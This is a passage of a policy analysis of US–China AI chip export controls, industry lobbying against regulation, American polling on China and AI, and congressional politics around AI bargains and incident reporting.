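Nvidia has been the most powerful opponent of chip controls. It lobbied with White House support to remove the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill, and Banks says it spent $5 million on the effort. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted tighter controls, according to Transformer. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls.

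Companies sometimes say different things in public and in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking required by the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him that of course they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

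By December Nvidia had largely stopped fighting tighter controls. It announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that lets American auditors track its chips. When Huang testified on 3 December, Banks asked why he now supported a bill like the one Nvidia had fought. Nvidia has also stopped selling licensed H200s, so it has less to lose from a ban. Advocates of looser controls have therefore lost their richest ally, at least for now.

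The rivalry is also useful to companies that want less regulation at home. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies it said would help China.

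Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". People who want to sell chips, people who want to withhold them, and people who oppose safety tests have all cited China to make their case. Some surely believe what they say, but an agreement that calmed the rivalry would weaken an argument they all rely on. Few businesses would gain enough from rough parity or separate spheres to lobby for either.

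### What voters have told pollsters

Voters seem less hostile to cooperation with China than Congress is. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 3,600 American adults whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. A third chose enemy, down from 42 per cent a year earlier, and 56 per cent chose competitor.

That July the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about 2,100 adults how the country should deal with China's growing power. Fifty-three per cent preferred friendly cooperation and engagement, up from 40 per cent in 2024, while 44 per cent preferred working actively to limit that power.

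In spring 2025, Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules, and 9 per cent chose faster development.

These answers suggest that a president could talk to Beijing about AI safety without angering most voters. They are weaker evidence of support for accommodation, because none of the questions mentioned any tradeoffs. Someone who likes "friendly cooperation" may still object to selling China H200s, and someone who would accept slower AI may change their mind if told that China would then take the lead. All three polls also predate the summits and the Megaspeed scandal.

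### The new Congress and a bargain between two leaders

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but they are unlikely to make chip sales easier. Only two members of the House committee voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, supports all three bills now attached to the defence bill. If she becomes chair, she will control the hearings and can subpoena the officials who approved the H200 licences.

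Guardrails may have better political prospects. Democratic officials began the AI talks with China in 2024, and a Democratic Congress is more likely than the present one to make American companies report serious accidents, which the incident channel depends on. But Trump has said he will not allow strong regulation. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

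Trump's personal bargaining with Xi makes accommodation easier to start. He offered the H200 chip and agreed to the incident channel without asking Congress, and his reputation for toughness gives him some protection on the right. After the Megaspeed scandal, Republican senator John Kennedy demanded that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explain the chip sales "in front of God and country". Republicans mostly directed their anger at Lutnick, even though Trump had defended the delay.

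The same method makes a bargain harder to keep. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump's own successor could drop his understandings with Xi the same way. In 2015, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton warned Iran that the next president could cancel its nuclear deal with Barack Obama, and in 2018 Trump did. Cotton is now the lead Senate sponsor of the Chip Security Act, according to FDD Action (2026), which lobbied for the bill.

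Beijing can take this into account when it decides what to offer. Suppose an American concession is worth *B* a year to China. Trump has about two years left, and there is a probability *k* that the next president keeps the concession for a four-year term. Over six years Beijing can expect to gain

2*B* + 4*kB*.

If *k* is one quarter, the concession is worth 3*B*. If Congress wrote the concession into law and raised *k* to three quarters, it would be worth 5*B*, and Washington could ask for considerably more in return. A president who bypasses Congress therefore gets a quicker deal but probably a smaller one.

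Congressional hostility can also help Trump negotiate. If the defence bill becomes law, he can truthfully tell Xi that he cannot sell Blackwell chips, and Xi will have less reason to hold out for them.

### Whether fear of AI could build a coalition

Foreign policy restraint has never drawn much public support for limits on AI. Supporting restraint means accepting that a rival may be America's equal, and the main benefit is avoiding a war. Fear of AI could attract people whom restraint cannot. Voters who distrust Beijing and voters who distrust Silicon Valley might both support a limit on dangerous systems, as long as it also bound China, without having to agree that the United States should do less in the world.

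The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is a partly encouraging precedent. Many of its supporters feared nuclear war but had no sympathy for Moscow. In May 1983 the House passed a resolution calling for a mutual and verifiable freeze, by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Fear of war had made limits popular, but Congress was still unwilling to give up a weapon before Moscow agreed.

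An AI coalition would probably divide over chips in much the same way. Before the January vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that also campaigns for AI safety rules, gave Republicans arguments for the bill (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). The group noted in its fact sheet that China admits it can't beat the United States in AI without better chips. Groups like this could support inspections and a shared limit on training while opposing every chip sale.

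Opponents can also portray safety talks as a favour to Beijing. When Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill in the spring of 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A coalition would be better protected from this charge if it first demanded that American companies be required to report accidents. Supporters could defend that requirement as consumer protection whatever China did, and the reports would give Washington information to share with Beijing over the incident channel.
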